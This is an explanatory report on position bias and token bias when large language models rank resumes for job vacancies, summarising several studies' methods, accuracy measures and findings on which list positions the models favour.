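# Position Bias and Token Bias When Language Models Rank Lists of Job Candidates

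## How a language model ranks a list of resumes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can rank job applicants when a recruiter or job platform gives it a job posting and a batch of resumes in one prompt and asks for the candidates in order of fit. The order should depend only on what the posting and resumes contain, but two biases can also affect it. Position bias is a tendency to favour or neglect a candidate because of its place in the input list. Token bias is a tendency to favour or avoid a label, such as "A" or "D", whatever resume it labels. Both are known from multiple-choice tests, where models favour certain option positions or letters regardless of the right answer. The main study of the two together in hiring is Du and Liu's *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026). The two Tsinghua University researchers presented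 an early version of their ranker in *Large Language Models for Listwise Talent Recommendation* (2024).

### Three ranking formats

In pointwise ranking, the model sees the job posting and one resume per prompt and scores that resume, and software then sorts the resumes by score. In pairwise ranking, each prompt contains the posting and two resumes, the model picks the better fit, and a sorting procedure combines these choices into a ranking. In listwise ranking, a single prompt contains the posting and all the resumes, and the model ranks them all at once.

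Du and Liu object to the pointwise format partly because the model has to process the same posting again with every resume. In their main dataset, a posting averages 352 tokens (the words or pieces of words a model processes) and a resume 1,214. For 15 candidates, separate prompts contain about 23,500 tokens of postings and resumes, and one joint prompt contains about 18,600, only about a fifth less. Comparing every pair would take 105 prompts and about 292,000 tokens, though *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) lists sorting methods that need far fewer comparisons.

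The better argument for the listwise format is that it lets the model compare candidates with one another, which pointwise scoring does not. Sources disagree on how well models do this. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* rates listwise ranking as the most accurate of the three formats but warns of problems with long inputs and position bias. *ListK* (2026) says that general-purpose models rank lists poorly because their usual training does not suit the task, and that their pointwise scores are often unreliable too. Pointwise ranking has the clear advantage that no candidate can gain or lose from their place in a list, because the prompt does not contain one.

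### From prompt to ranking

In one vacancy from Du and Liu's data, a company in Shenzhen that trains other firms' employees wants a sales manager with at least three years' experience. Suppose there are four candidates, and the fourth is the general sales manager whom a recruiter actually approved for the job. That person's resume is the matched resume, the only one in the list known to fit the job.

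Du and Liu begin their prompt by telling the model that it is responsible for filling a vacancy and should rank the resumes by how well they match the job description, best match first. The job description comes next, followed by the four resumes, each under a line with its ID, A through D in order. The prompt ends with an instruction to return only the sorted IDs in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

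These letters are ID tokens, and ranking resumes without them is impractical. In a multiple-choice test with short options, an experimenter can remove the letters and have the model write out the option it chooses. Writing out 15 resumes of 1,214 tokens each would take more than 18,000 tokens, while 15 letters convey the same order. The model therefore has to refer to each candidate by a label, and any bias it has toward particular labels affects the ranking.

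There are two ways to get a ranking from the model. In the first, generated ranking, the model writes out the order, such as "B, D, A, C", and software extracts it from the text. Du and Liu call this explicit recommendation. It works with any model that returns text, including commercial models available only through a programming interface.

The model writes its ranking as text, so it may repeat an ID, invent one or leave one out. *RankLLM* (2025), which describes a software package for ranking, sorts malformed answers into wrong format, repetition and missing documents. In the experiments in *Likert or Not* (2025), listwise ranking produced more format errors than pointwise scoring, where the model writes only a single integer. Documents that still had no valid rank after the retries went last in their batch. A hiring system with the same rule would put an applicant at the bottom of the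 list because of a formatting error.

Models seem to break the required format more often when lists are longer. In *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B ranked images of people, and fewer than 1% of its answers broke the format when the list had under 16 items. The rate rose steeply from 16 items onward, and in the worst settings up to a third of queries needed at least one more call to the model. A correction prompt fixed nearly all the failures, leaving at most 2.6% of queries without a valid ranking.

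Generation is also slow, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. In *SPD*, Laftchiev, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) timed a ranker at Meta that took 88 milliseconds to produce a 39-token answer. Only 28 milliseconds of that went to processing the prompt.

First-token scoring, Du and Liu's "implicit recommendation", avoids the writing altogether. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the ID tokens included. The method takes the probabilities of the IDs and rescales them to add up to 1:

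$$\text{score}(c_j)=\frac{P(\mathrm{ID}(c_j)\mid x)}{\sum_{s=1}^{N}P(\mathrm{ID}(c_s)\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *N* is the number of candidates and ID(*c<sub>j</sub>*) is the label of candidate *c<sub>j</sub>*. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.30, C 0.05 and D 0.15, with the remaining 0.40 spread over tokens that are not labels. The four label probabilities sum to 0.60, and dividing each by this sum gives scores of 0.17, 0.50, 0.08 and 0.25, so the ranking is again B, D, A, C. This method needs one pass through the model, and its ranking cannot repeat or omit a candidate.

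The method needs access to the probabilities. Du and Liu slightly overstate this limitation when they call the method infeasible for closed models. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models in the same test offered nothing comparable. Twenty tokens are enough for a question with a few options, but with 15 resumes, a weak candidate's label could easily fall outside the top 20, leaving that candidate without a score.

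Labels also have to be single tokens. *FIRST* (Reddy, Doo and colleagues, 2024), which ranked search passages this way, used letters because tokenisers commonly split numbers above 9 into several tokens.

A more basic worry is that the probabilities describe only which label comes first in the answer. Using them to fill the lower places assumes that the runner-up for first place is also the second-best candidate, and so on down the list. Reddy and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing rankings based on first-token probabilities with rankings the model generated in full. The two agreed considerably more often in RankZephyr, which was already trained to write rankings, than in a pretrained model without that training. The assumption is therefore least reliable for general-purpose models used without ranking training.

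A model also may not begin its answer with a label. An answer in JSON starts with a bracket, which may be why Du and Liu drop the format instruction when they use first-token scoring. They also cite work on multiple-choice questions in which the most probable option letter often differed from the answer the model then wrote. The formula hides this problem because the rescaled scores add up to 1 whether the labels hold 0.6 of the probability or 0.006.

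### What a fair ranker would do

Suppose the recruiter reverses the list of four and submits it again. The former D is now A, the former C is now B, and so on. Nothing about the candidates has changed, so the correct answer goes from B, D, A, C to C, A, D, B, which names the same people in the same order. This property is permutation invariance: reordering the input list leaves the ranking unchanged. For a posting *g*, a candidate list *C* and a ranker *F*, it requires

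$$F(g,\lambda(C))=F(g,C)$$

for every reordering λ. Du and Liu treat it as fundamental to listwise ranking, because a pool of candidates is a set and has no first or last member. Traditional recommender systems typically satisfy it.

A model that answered B, D, A, C both before and after the resumes were reversed would be ranking positions or letters and ignoring the candidates. The reversal could not show which, because in the ordinary prompt the first resume is always labeled A and the second always B.

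"Position bias" has an older meaning in research on search engines and recommender systems, where it usually refers to people's tendency to click more on the items at the top of a results page, whatever their merit. A system that learns from those clicks then ranks the same items highly again. This report uses the term for a bias in how the model treats its input, which arises before recruiters see the ranking and doesn't depend on how much of it they read.

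### Scoring a ranking

Three measures of accuracy recur in this research, and all are simple when a list contains exactly one matched resume. In the example, the sales manager, D, came second.

Recall at K (R@K) is the share of matched resumes that rank in the top K. If a list has one match and it ranks second, R@1 is 0 and R@2 is 1. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all lists of 1 divided by the matched resume's rank, which is 1/2 for second place. With one match, normalised discounted cumulative gain at K (NDCG@K) is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the match is in the top K and 0 otherwise, so second place scores 0.63 when K is at least 2. With several matches, it is the sum of these values divided by the highest possible sum. If the matched resumes for three jobs rank first, second and fourth among four candidates, the average R@1 is 0.33, MRR is 0.58 and the average NDCG@4 is 0.69.

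MRR depends heavily on the top of the list. Moving a match from second place to first adds 0.5, while moving it from fifteenth to eighth adds less than 0.06.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would score. With 15 candidates in random order and one match, R@1 averages 1/15, or 0.067, and R@5 averages 0.333. The average reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15)/15, about 0.221. An MRR of 0.22 is therefore no better than shuffling the resumes, though it may look like a poor but real result.

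### Two datasets and four models

Du and Liu's main dataset, HRT, comes from a human resources company's platform and covers about a year. It contains 29,057 resumes, 1,198 job postings and 30,810 pairs in which a recruiter approved the resume for the job. The original texts are in Chinese. Each test list combines one approved resume with 14 drawn at random from resumes without a recorded match to the job. The random draws make the test easy, since many of the 14 will come from unrelated occupations. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a resume without a recorded match may still be from someone who could do the job.

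The second dataset, JobRec, comes from a public competition that the job site CareerBuilder ran in 2012. Its resumes reduce work histories to job titles and average only 44 tokens, while its job postings average 402. Du and Liu also reverse the roles on JobRec, so the model ranks 15 jobs for one candidate. The small model also differs, with 20 billion parameters instead of 6 billion. Differences in results between the two datasets could therefore have several causes, and HRT is the better guide to how models rank resumes.

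Four listwise rankers matter most on HRT. ChatGLM3-6B is a small open-weight model, used as released and read by first-token scoring. GLM-4-Plus is a large commercial model that writes out its rankings; Du and Liu say it has more than 100 billion parameters. L3TR-minus and L3TR are versions of ChatGLM3-6B that Du and Liu fine-tuned, or trained further, on recruitment data. L3TR-minus had ordinary fine-tuning on lists of resumes, while L3TR combined fine-tuning with changes to how the model handles the list. The table gives their accuracy on lists of 15 before any correction for bias, with pointwise results for the two untuned models.

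| Ranker on HRT | Format | R@1 | R@5 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.221 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | listwise | 0.0792 | 0.3564 | 0.2276 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | pointwise | 0.3267 | 0.7030 | 0.5033 |
| GLM-4-Plus | listwise | 0.6815 | 0.8311 | 0.7781 |
| GLM-4-Plus | pointwise | 0.6238 | 0.8191 | 0.7484 |
| L3TR-minus | listwise | 0.7046 | 0.8284 | 0.7682 |
| L3TR | listwise | 0.7953 | 0.8762 | 0.8377 |

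The untuned small model does hardly better than chance when it sees the whole list. With ten candidates, its listwise MRR is 0.2389, below the 0.293 expected from a random order. The same model can tell a good match from a bad one when it sees one resume at a time, so the failure lies in how it handles the list, or in how first-token scoring extracts the ranking, and not in understanding resumes. Because the model makes almost no use of the resumes when it ranks a list, it would be unwise to apply measurements of its position bias to stronger models.

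GLM-4-Plus shows the opposite pattern, with an MRR of 0.7781 listwise and 0.7484 pointwise. Its listwise advantage is much larger on JobRec, at 0.7234 against 0.5417. Du and Liu attribute this to the larger model's stronger grasp of context. That is plausible, but their small models use first-token scoring and the large one uses generated ranking, so the experiment does not show whether the difference comes from model size or from how the ranking is read out.

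Fine-tuning brings the small model level with the large one. L3TR-minus still does not beat TALLRec, a pointwise ranker fine-tuned from the same base model, which reaches an MRR of 0.8134. L3TR does beat TALLRec, but the MRR of 0.8531 that Du and Liu report for it includes corrections for bias. These figures are averages over many lists and can hide large swings, which appear only when an experimenter moves the matched resume through all 15 places.

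### Ranking twenty close candidates

*CONFIT v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, because the language model has to order 20 plausible candidates. An embedding model first picks the 20 resumes closest to the posting by turning each document into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The resumes average 1,238 tokens, about as long as those in HRT, and 20 of them would make a very long prompt, so the language model ranks four at a time, starting at the bottom of the list. It summarises the job, assesses each resume, compares them and writes an order such as 2 > 3 > 1 > 4. Software applies that order and moves the four-resume window up two places, and the process repeats until the window reaches the top. This pass through the list runs twice, for a total of 18 calls to the language model.

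A small model without fine-tuning again made the ranking worse: Qwen3-8B lowered NDCG@10 from 0.523, the score of the embedding model's own order, to 0.490. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of 2025, raised it to 0.574 and 0.579, and Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.614. On a second dataset with much shorter resumes, GPT-5 lowered the score of the starting order from 0.803 to 0.748. Some of these apparent errors may be sound judgements. When Yu and colleagues inspected difficult training cases, they found many resumes that looked stronger than the accepted one, probably from people who had never applied.

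Sliding windows also add an order effect separate from any bias in the model. Only two resumes carry over from each window to the next, so even if the model judged every group of four perfectly, two passes would guarantee only the first four places. The order of the other 16 could still depend on where each resume started.

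## Position bias when one resume is clearly the best

Position bias is easiest to detect when one candidate in the list is known to be the best. If only that candidate's resume moves and the others keep their order, the right answer stays the same, so a ranker without position bias gives the resume the same rank wherever it appears. Accuracy that varies with the resume's position indicates position bias.

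In a position sweep of the earlier example, an experimenter submits the list of the sales manager and three weaker candidates four times, with the manager's resume first, then second, third and fourth. If the model ranks the manager first, second, third and second, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5, and their average is 0.58. The manager's rank varies from first to third depending on where the resume appears, but the average doesn't show this. A mediocre ranker unaffected by position could have a similar average.

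A test with many lists calculates the accuracy at each place *q* separately:

$$\mathrm{MRR}(q)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_t(q)}$$

Here *T* is the set of test lists, and rank<sub>*t*</sub>(*q*) is the rank the model gives the matched resume in list *t* when that resume is at position *q*. Permutation invariance requires the same value at every position, so a fair ranker's curve is flat.

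Random shuffling also produces a flat line, at 0.221 for 15 candidates, so a flat line alone doesn't show that a ranker is good. The average over all places shows little about bias. A ranker that always returned the list in its input order would score 1 at the first place, 0.5 at the second and 0.07 at the fifteenth, and would also average 0.221.

### Moving one match through fifteen places

Du and Liu ran such a sweep on lists of 15 resumes from HRT, with the candidates sorted alphabetically by name and the labels A to O running down the list. They moved the match through all 15 places while the other 14 resumes kept their order. For each place, they built five different candidate sets and averaged the results. A sweep needs 15 prompts per list, whereas testing every order of 15 resumes would take about 1.3 trillion.

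The untuned small model, ChatGLM3-6B, did well only when the match came first. Its accuracy fell sharply as the match moved down the list and recovered only slightly at the last place. On HRT as a whole, this model hardly beats chance when it ranks lists. If its average in the sweep was similar, it typically ranked matches elsewhere in the list lower than a random order would have. It therefore behaved much like the ranker that returns its input unchanged, and its success at the first place is poor evidence that it recognised a good resume.

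GLM-4-Plus was more accurate overall, but it did better when the match was near either end of the list than in the middle. Du and Liu compare this with Nelson Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*, which found that language models given several long documents may overlook those in the middle. Yupeng Hou and colleagues had earlier tested models on recommendation without task-specific training, and found that they selected a relevant item more often when it came early in the prompt and much less often when it came at the end.

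Fine-tuning on recruitment data alone did not remove position bias. L3TR-minus was still highly sensitive to where the matching resume appeared in the list, while L3TR's curve was nearly flat. The section on causes explains how L3TR differs.

Du and Liu plot the results and describe them in words but give no table of values for each place, so the shapes of these curves are better established than the sizes of the differences between places. If the five candidate sets differed from place to place, as their description suggests, some bumps in the curves could come from easier or harder competitors. That noise is probably small, because L3TR's curve was almost flat in the same test.

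A more serious concern is that both fine-tuned models had probably seen the right answers before, since Du and Liu report that they drew the 100 matched pairs for their bias tests from the training data. This may have raised both models' accuracy at every position. It does not explain the difference between them, because L3TR-minus was trained on the same data and its accuracy still varied widely by position.

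A hiring system might well sort applicants alphabetically, as Du and Liu did by default. If the model favoured the first place, people whose names come early in the alphabet would have an advantage in vacancy after vacancy. Sorting by application date would instead favour whoever applied first, or last if the newest applications were listed first.

### Building resumes with a known order

The matched resume in an HRT list may not be the only suitable one. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by using resumes built so that their correct order was known in advance. It takes this method from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where a candidate who has all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should rank higher.

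Roy and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore started with 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, covering information technology, legal services, healthcare operations, medicine and education. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sorted each job's criteria into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a baseline resume that met only the required ones. For a backend software engineer, the baseline described three years of Go programming and experience with REST APIs, SQL databases and automated testing.

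The researchers then chose three required and three preferred qualifications for each job. They made weaker versions of the resume by removing evidence of one, two or all three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding evidence of one, two or all three preferred ones. For example, one weaker engineering resume leaves out SQL, and one stronger version adds Docker, a tool for packaging software. Three qualifications can be combined in seven ways, so each job has seven weaker versions, seven stronger ones and the baseline. With 14 jobs, that makes 210 resumes.

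Only some pairs of these resumes have a known winner. An engineer who lacks only SQL should rank above one who lacks both SQL and automated testing. The rule doesn't rank an engineer who lacks only SQL against one who lacks only testing, because each has a skill the other lacks.

Fifteen domain experts checked the intended order by comparing baseline resumes with edited versions. The main text reports average agreement of 81%, and the appendix reports that 79.6% of 186 judgements went in the expected direction. Both figures are well above chance, but about a fifth of the judgements went against the design or called the resumes equal. The form also highlighted the edited passages, which made the experts' task somewhat easier.

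Every pair in this check differed by a single qualification, the smallest difference in the set, so the experts' disagreement is weak evidence about pairs that differ by two or three. In the closest pairs, the better resume was designed to be better, but a reader may not find it obviously better.

### The stronger resume does best when it comes last

Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They first had the models judge each resume separately, 20 times per resume. This shows whether a model's judgments reflect the difference in qualifications when order can't affect them.

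The models' scores mostly rose and fell with the candidates' qualifications. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score out of 100 fell in all 14 jobs, and when they added three preferred ones, it rose in all 14. Nemotron-3-Ultra's average also fell in all 14 jobs after the removals, but it rose in only nine after the additions. When the researchers removed a single qualification, each model's average fell in 11 of the 14 jobs.

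In the pairwise test, Roy and colleagues gave each model two resumes, and it could name the stronger candidate or declare a tie. They presented every pair in both orders. All four models selected the stronger resume significantly more often when it came second. The researchers report that Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it "58% more" often, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more.

These two figures are ambiguous because they could be percentage points or relative increases. If Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger resume in 40% of trials when it came first, for example, a gain of 58 percentage points would raise that to 98% when the resume came second, while a relative gain of 58% would raise it only to 63%. The only other information is that both models picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first, which fits either reading. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size could range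 from substantial to very large.

Roy and colleagues also conclude that when the stronger resume comes first, these two models are more likely to select the weaker one. That does not follow from the figure they give, because the models could also declare a tie. A model that chose the stronger resume 40% of the time might have declared a tie in most of the remaining trials and rarely chosen the weaker resume.

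Castleman and colleagues gave nine models similar pairs of resumes and let them decline to choose. For the median model, 93% of the errors were refusals to choose, and 7% were choices of the weaker candidate. The share of refusals was 94% for DeepSeek 3.1, an earlier model from the developer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The order of a pair may therefore affect whether a model distinguishes between the candidates more than it affects which one the model chooses. The stronger applicant loses the advantage with either kind of error, but a recruiter who receives a tie at least knows that the pair needs another look.

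Castleman and colleagues randomised the order within each pair of resumes and averaged the results. This keeps order from favouring the stronger or the weaker candidates as a group, but the average accuracy can hide a large difference between the two orders. A model that chose the stronger resume 98% of the time when it came second and 40% of the time when it came first would be reported as 69% accurate.

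The position effect had the same direction in the test with four resumes. Roy and colleagues presented each group in all 24 possible orders, so the strongest resume appeared in each position six times, once with every arrangement of the other three. This controls for the order of the competitors more thoroughly than a sweep, which tries only one arrangement of them in each set. The strongest resume was the most likely choice overall, but its chances were highest when it came last and declined as it moved toward the top. This was true both for the groups with missing required qualifications and for those with added preferred ones.

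Unlike GLM-4-Plus, which favored the candidate listed first, these models put that candidate at the greatest disadvantage.

### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect the direction of the bias.

| | Du and Liu | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGLM3-6B, two fine-tuned versions of it, GLM-4-Plus | MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra, GPT-OSS-120B |
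| Resumes per prompt | 15 | 2 or 4 |
| Competitors | 14 resumes drawn at random | Other versions of the same resume |
| Task | Rank everyone, best first | Name the stronger of two or declare a tie; choose among four |
| Measure | MRR | How often the model selects the strongest resume |
| Best place, untuned models | First, or both ends | Last |

The choice of model clearly matters to some extent. ChatGLM3-6B and GLM-4-Plus had differently shaped curves on the same kind of list, though part of that difference may come from how each model's rankings were read out. L3TR-minus and L3TR are a cleaner comparison because they share a base model and a scoring method, but only one is sensitive to position.

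The models alone are less likely to explain the reversal. The four models in *Can AI Judge You?* come from four developers, and all of them favoured the later resume. A shared feature of the test could produce that agreement more easily than four separate quirks could. These models are also newer than the ones in the other study, so a change in how developers train models might be responsible. However, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that five models favoured candidates listed first, which is evidence against a general shift toward the last place, although the applications in that study differed only in the applicant's name.

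List length is a plausible cause. A model may lose track of the middle of a prompt with 15 full resumes but not one with two or four. But neither study's results are enough to test this. Roy and colleagues found bias in the same direction with two resumes as with four, which is a narrow range. Du and Liu also tested lists of 10, 20 and 30, and GLM-4-Plus's MRR fell from 0.796 with 10 candidates to 0.699 with 30, though some decline is inevitable as competitors are added. They report only averages for these lists, not results for each position, so their data can't show whether the best position changes with length.

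Prompt layout might also matter, because it determines what appears next to the job description and what comes just before the answer. When Du and Liu use first-token scoring, their prompt has no closing format instruction, so the last resume comes directly before the model's answer. Even so, the small model improved only slightly when the matching resume was last. Being close to the answer therefore gave a resume little advantage in that model. Roy and colleagues do not print their comparison prompts, so readers cannot check whether the layout was similar.

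For the same reason, the effect of the wording is unknown. Ranking 15 people means judging all of them, which picking one person to advance does not require. *Can AI Judge You?* describes the four-resume test as a ranking in one passage and as a choice of one candidate in another. Small additions to a prompt could also affect the bias. Castleman and colleagues included a warning against favouring the first candidate in two of their rephrased prompts. A similar warning in the later study could have made the models overcorrect, but there is no evidence that its prompts contained one.

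Another possible cause is how similar the candidates are. A model can probably rule out most of the random competitors in an HRT list quickly, but versions of one resume share nearly all their text, so it has to find the few passages that differ. It may detect an extra qualification more readily in the second resume because it has already processed the version without it. This explanation would fit the pairwise results, but Roy and colleagues did not test it. The next section covers near-equal candidates.

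Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the two studies cannot separate their effects. A useful start would be to give DeepSeek-V4-Pro the 15-resume lists from HRT with Du and Liu's prompt. If it favoured the first place or both ends, the model alone could not explain the studies' different results, and shortening the same lists to four resumes would then show whether list length could. Without such tests, an employer cannot infer the best place in its own system from either study and would have to run a sweep with the model, prompt and list length it uses.

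### Place and label move together

A plain sweep also ties each label to its place, as the reversed list of four does, so moving the match from first place to fourth changes its label from A to D. A fall in accuracy could come from the new place, the new label or both, and collecting more data would not separate these causes.

A model with pure position bias would always pick the first resume, and a model with pure token bias would always pick the resume labeled A. The two models would give identical answers throughout the sweep, so their curves would be the same.

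The two biases can also cancel each other out. A model that favoured the first place but avoided the letter A might produce a flat curve and appear fair. L3TR's nearly flat curve is therefore good evidence that it ranks consistently when the labels run in the usual order, but the curve alone does not rule out opposing biases.

The results of Roy and colleagues may have the same problem, depending on how they labelled the candidates. If they assigned labels by position, the last of the four resumes always had the same label, and the models may have favoured that label. If each resume kept its label in all 24 orders, the label cannot explain why the same resume did better in last place. In Du and Liu's sweep, the only way to separate the effects of position and label is to break the fixed pairing between them, for example by giving the first resume the label D.

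## Position bias when candidates are close or equal

Du and Liu, like Roy and colleagues, could look for position bias by measuring lost accuracy because each of their lists had one best resume. This doesn't work when two candidates are equally good, because neither choice is wrong. If a model always picks the first of two sales managers with matching records, the order alone decides who gets the interview, but the model's accuracy score doesn't fall.

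Position bias also seems to be strongest when the options differ little in quality, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. In an early hiring example, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used prompts meant to give a candidate an even chance of selection. GPT-4 often gave that candidate a probability close to 0 or 1 instead, and the probability changed with the order of the list, though the candidates' labels may have contributed.

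Without a right answer, experimenters can show each pair in both orders and count how often the first-listed candidate wins. A model that judges only content picks the same person both times, once from first place and once from second, so first place wins exactly half the time however strong the model's preferences are. In general,

$$\text{share won by first place}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a-b}{2}$$

where *a* is the share of pairs in which the first-listed candidate wins in both orders, and *b* is the share in which the second-listed candidate does. If first place wins 70% of the time, *a* exceeds *b* by 40 percentage points, so the winner changed with the order in at least 40% of pairs.

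### The favoured place changes with quality

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, ran this test on three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote resumes for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents, in sets of four that ranged from an outstanding career to minimal relevant experience. The researchers labeled the four levels Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak, and compared resumes only within a level. They gave the models no job posting. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it two resumes labeled Candidate 1 and Candidate 2, and asked for only the stronger candidate's name, so the model could not declare a tie.

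The researchers chose resumes that each model found hard to separate. In a pair, neither resume consistently beat the other, and in a group of three, each won in at least one of the six possible orders. This selection makes some order effect very likely, so the results can't show how often order decides between ordinary applicants. The selection doesn't determine which place benefits, however, and the favored place changed with the quality of the resumes. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to each place, in list order.

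| Quality | GPT-4o-mini, pairs | GPT-4o-mini, threes | Claude 3 Haiku, pairs | Claude 3 Haiku, threes | Llama 3 8B, pairs | Llama 3 8B, threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 / 0 | 90 / 9 / 1 | 63 / 37 | 52 / 20 / 28 | 82 / 18 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| Good | 23 / 77 | 8 / 86 / 6 | 11 / 89 | 29 / 47 / 24 | 83 / 17 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
| Mediocre | 3 / 97 | 2 / 92 / 6 | 1 / 99 | 6 / 36 / 58 | 8 / 92 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
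| Weak | 0 / 100 | 3 / 82 / 15 | 0 / 100 | 2 / 24 / 74 | 0 / 100 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

When comparing two candidates, all three models favoured the first if both resumes were excellent and the second if both were poor, but they switched at different levels of quality. With two Good resumes, Llama 3 8B still chose the first 83% of the time, while Claude 3 Haiku chose the second 89% of the time. Being listed first would therefore help an applicant with a Good resume if the employer used Llama 3 8B and hurt them if it used Claude 3 Haiku.

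In groups of three, later positions were also chosen more often as quality fell, but GPT-4o-mini shifted to the middle candidate, choosing it in 82% to 92% of cases at the three lower quality levels. Yin and colleagues call this a centrality bias and say that they know of no earlier report of it in people or models. For resumes, the evidence for this bias comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle candidate most often only at the Good level, where its choices did not differ significantly from an even split. The middle candidate was never Llama 3 8B's most frequent choice. Preferences for particular names, which the next section covers, weakened the position effect in these two models.

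The researchers repeated the experiment with wall colours for a child's room, where no names or careers could interfere. In pairs, the favoured position again moved from first to second as the options got worse. A larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the first colour in a pair 91% of the time at the highest quality level and 2% at the lowest. This suggests the pattern isn't confined to small models, but the researchers did not test Claude 4 Sonnet on resumes.

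It is unclear why the quality of the options would affect position bias. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, overrating options above that standard and underrating those below it. They acknowledge that this does not readily explain the preference for the middle option among three.

### Tie-breaks and reversed preferences

An order effect can arise in two ways. A model with no preference between two resumes still has to pick one, and it may do so by an arbitrary rule such as taking the first. Alternatively, the model may prefer one resume but pick the other because of the order. Yin and colleagues consider the tie-break relatively harmless, because neither candidate is worse, while a reversed preference can lead the model to pick a worse candidate.

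The way a tie between candidates is broken doesn't harm the employer, but it can harm applicants. If lists are alphabetical, a rule that always favours the same position will keep favouring the same people, whereas the effects of coin tosses would even out over many lists.

To tell the two apart, the researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At temperature 0, the model nearly always returns its most probable answer. At temperature 1, it samples from its probabilities, so a slight lean can show up in the frequencies over many repetitions. The researchers show each pair equally often in both orders and record the share of choices that go to each resume at the two temperatures. This gives three classes:

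- A *robust* preference gives one resume a share of about 1 at temperature 0 and more than 0.5 at temperature 1.
- A *fragile* preference gives each resume about 0.5 at temperature 0 but one of them more than 0.5 at temperature 1.
- *Indifference* gives each resume about 0.5 at both temperatures.

Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with an example in which a model gives resume A a value of 5 and resume B a value of 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and B wins by 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. Across both orders, each resume is chosen half the time, even though B has the slightly higher value.

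If temperature 1 adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first resume's value, A wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for B.

Changing B's value under the same rule produces the other two classes. When B's value is 5.5, B wins in both orders at temperature 0 and gets about 94% of the choices at temperature 1, so the preference is robust. When B's value is 5, the resumes are equal, and each gets half the choices at both temperatures.

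For real resumes, the researchers took one pair for each model and quality level, 12 in all, and ran 600 comparisons of each at temperature 1. Five pairs showed a statistically significant lean, which makes those preferences fragile. The strongest was Llama 3 8B's at the Mediocre level, where the model chose one resume 66% of the time, a ratio of nearly two to one (the paper's main text gives 1.5 for its example). Claude 3 Haiku split its choices between two Best resumes 49% to 51%, which is consistent with indifference. Because the researchers selected close pairs, the test included no robust preferences, but a model would presumably have one between an outstanding engineer and one with hardly any experience.

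Four of the five leans would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. The evidence for indifference in the other seven pairs is weaker. When a model always chooses the same position, each resume gets half the choices whether or not the model has a preference. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, chose the second of two Weak resumes 100% of the time even at temperature 1. Four of the seven pairs come from levels where one position won at least 99% of the time, so there may be preferences in those pairs that the method could not detect.

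"Inferior" here means the resume that the same model chooses less often over many repetitions. No recruiter judged which of the two was better. The experiment therefore shows that order can overturn a model's own average preference, but finding out whether the less suitable person wins as a result requires tests with a known best resume. Repeated queries can also serve as a remedy, as the section on ranking the same list several times explains.

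### First place wins in 21 of 22 models

Across a much larger set of models, position bias mostly favours the candidate listed first. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models for gender bias and later reanalysed the results for order effects. Each model received 700 job descriptions, ten for each of 70 professions. Each description came with two CVs for that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The model was asked to choose the more qualified candidate, then given the same pair again with the names swapped.

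The first-listed candidate won 63.5% of 30,690 usable decisions. The preference was statistically significant in 21 of the 22 models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which favoured the second candidate. Candidates with women's names won 56.9% of the same decisions, so being listed first moved the result about twice as far from an even split as having a woman's name did.

It is not entirely clear from Rozado's description whether the CVs swapped places between the two presentations or only the names did. If only the names were swapped, the better CV in a pair may have come first both times. But with 700 randomly assembled pairs, this kind of chance imbalance would typically shift the total by about two percentage points, far less than the 13.5 points Rozado found.

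The CVs were close in quality but not equal. Thirteen language models wrote them from similar prompts, and Rozado counts the narrow range of quality as a limitation. But Rozado points out that employers often choose among a few finalists with similar qualifications, so the experiment resembles the last stage of hiring more than the first.

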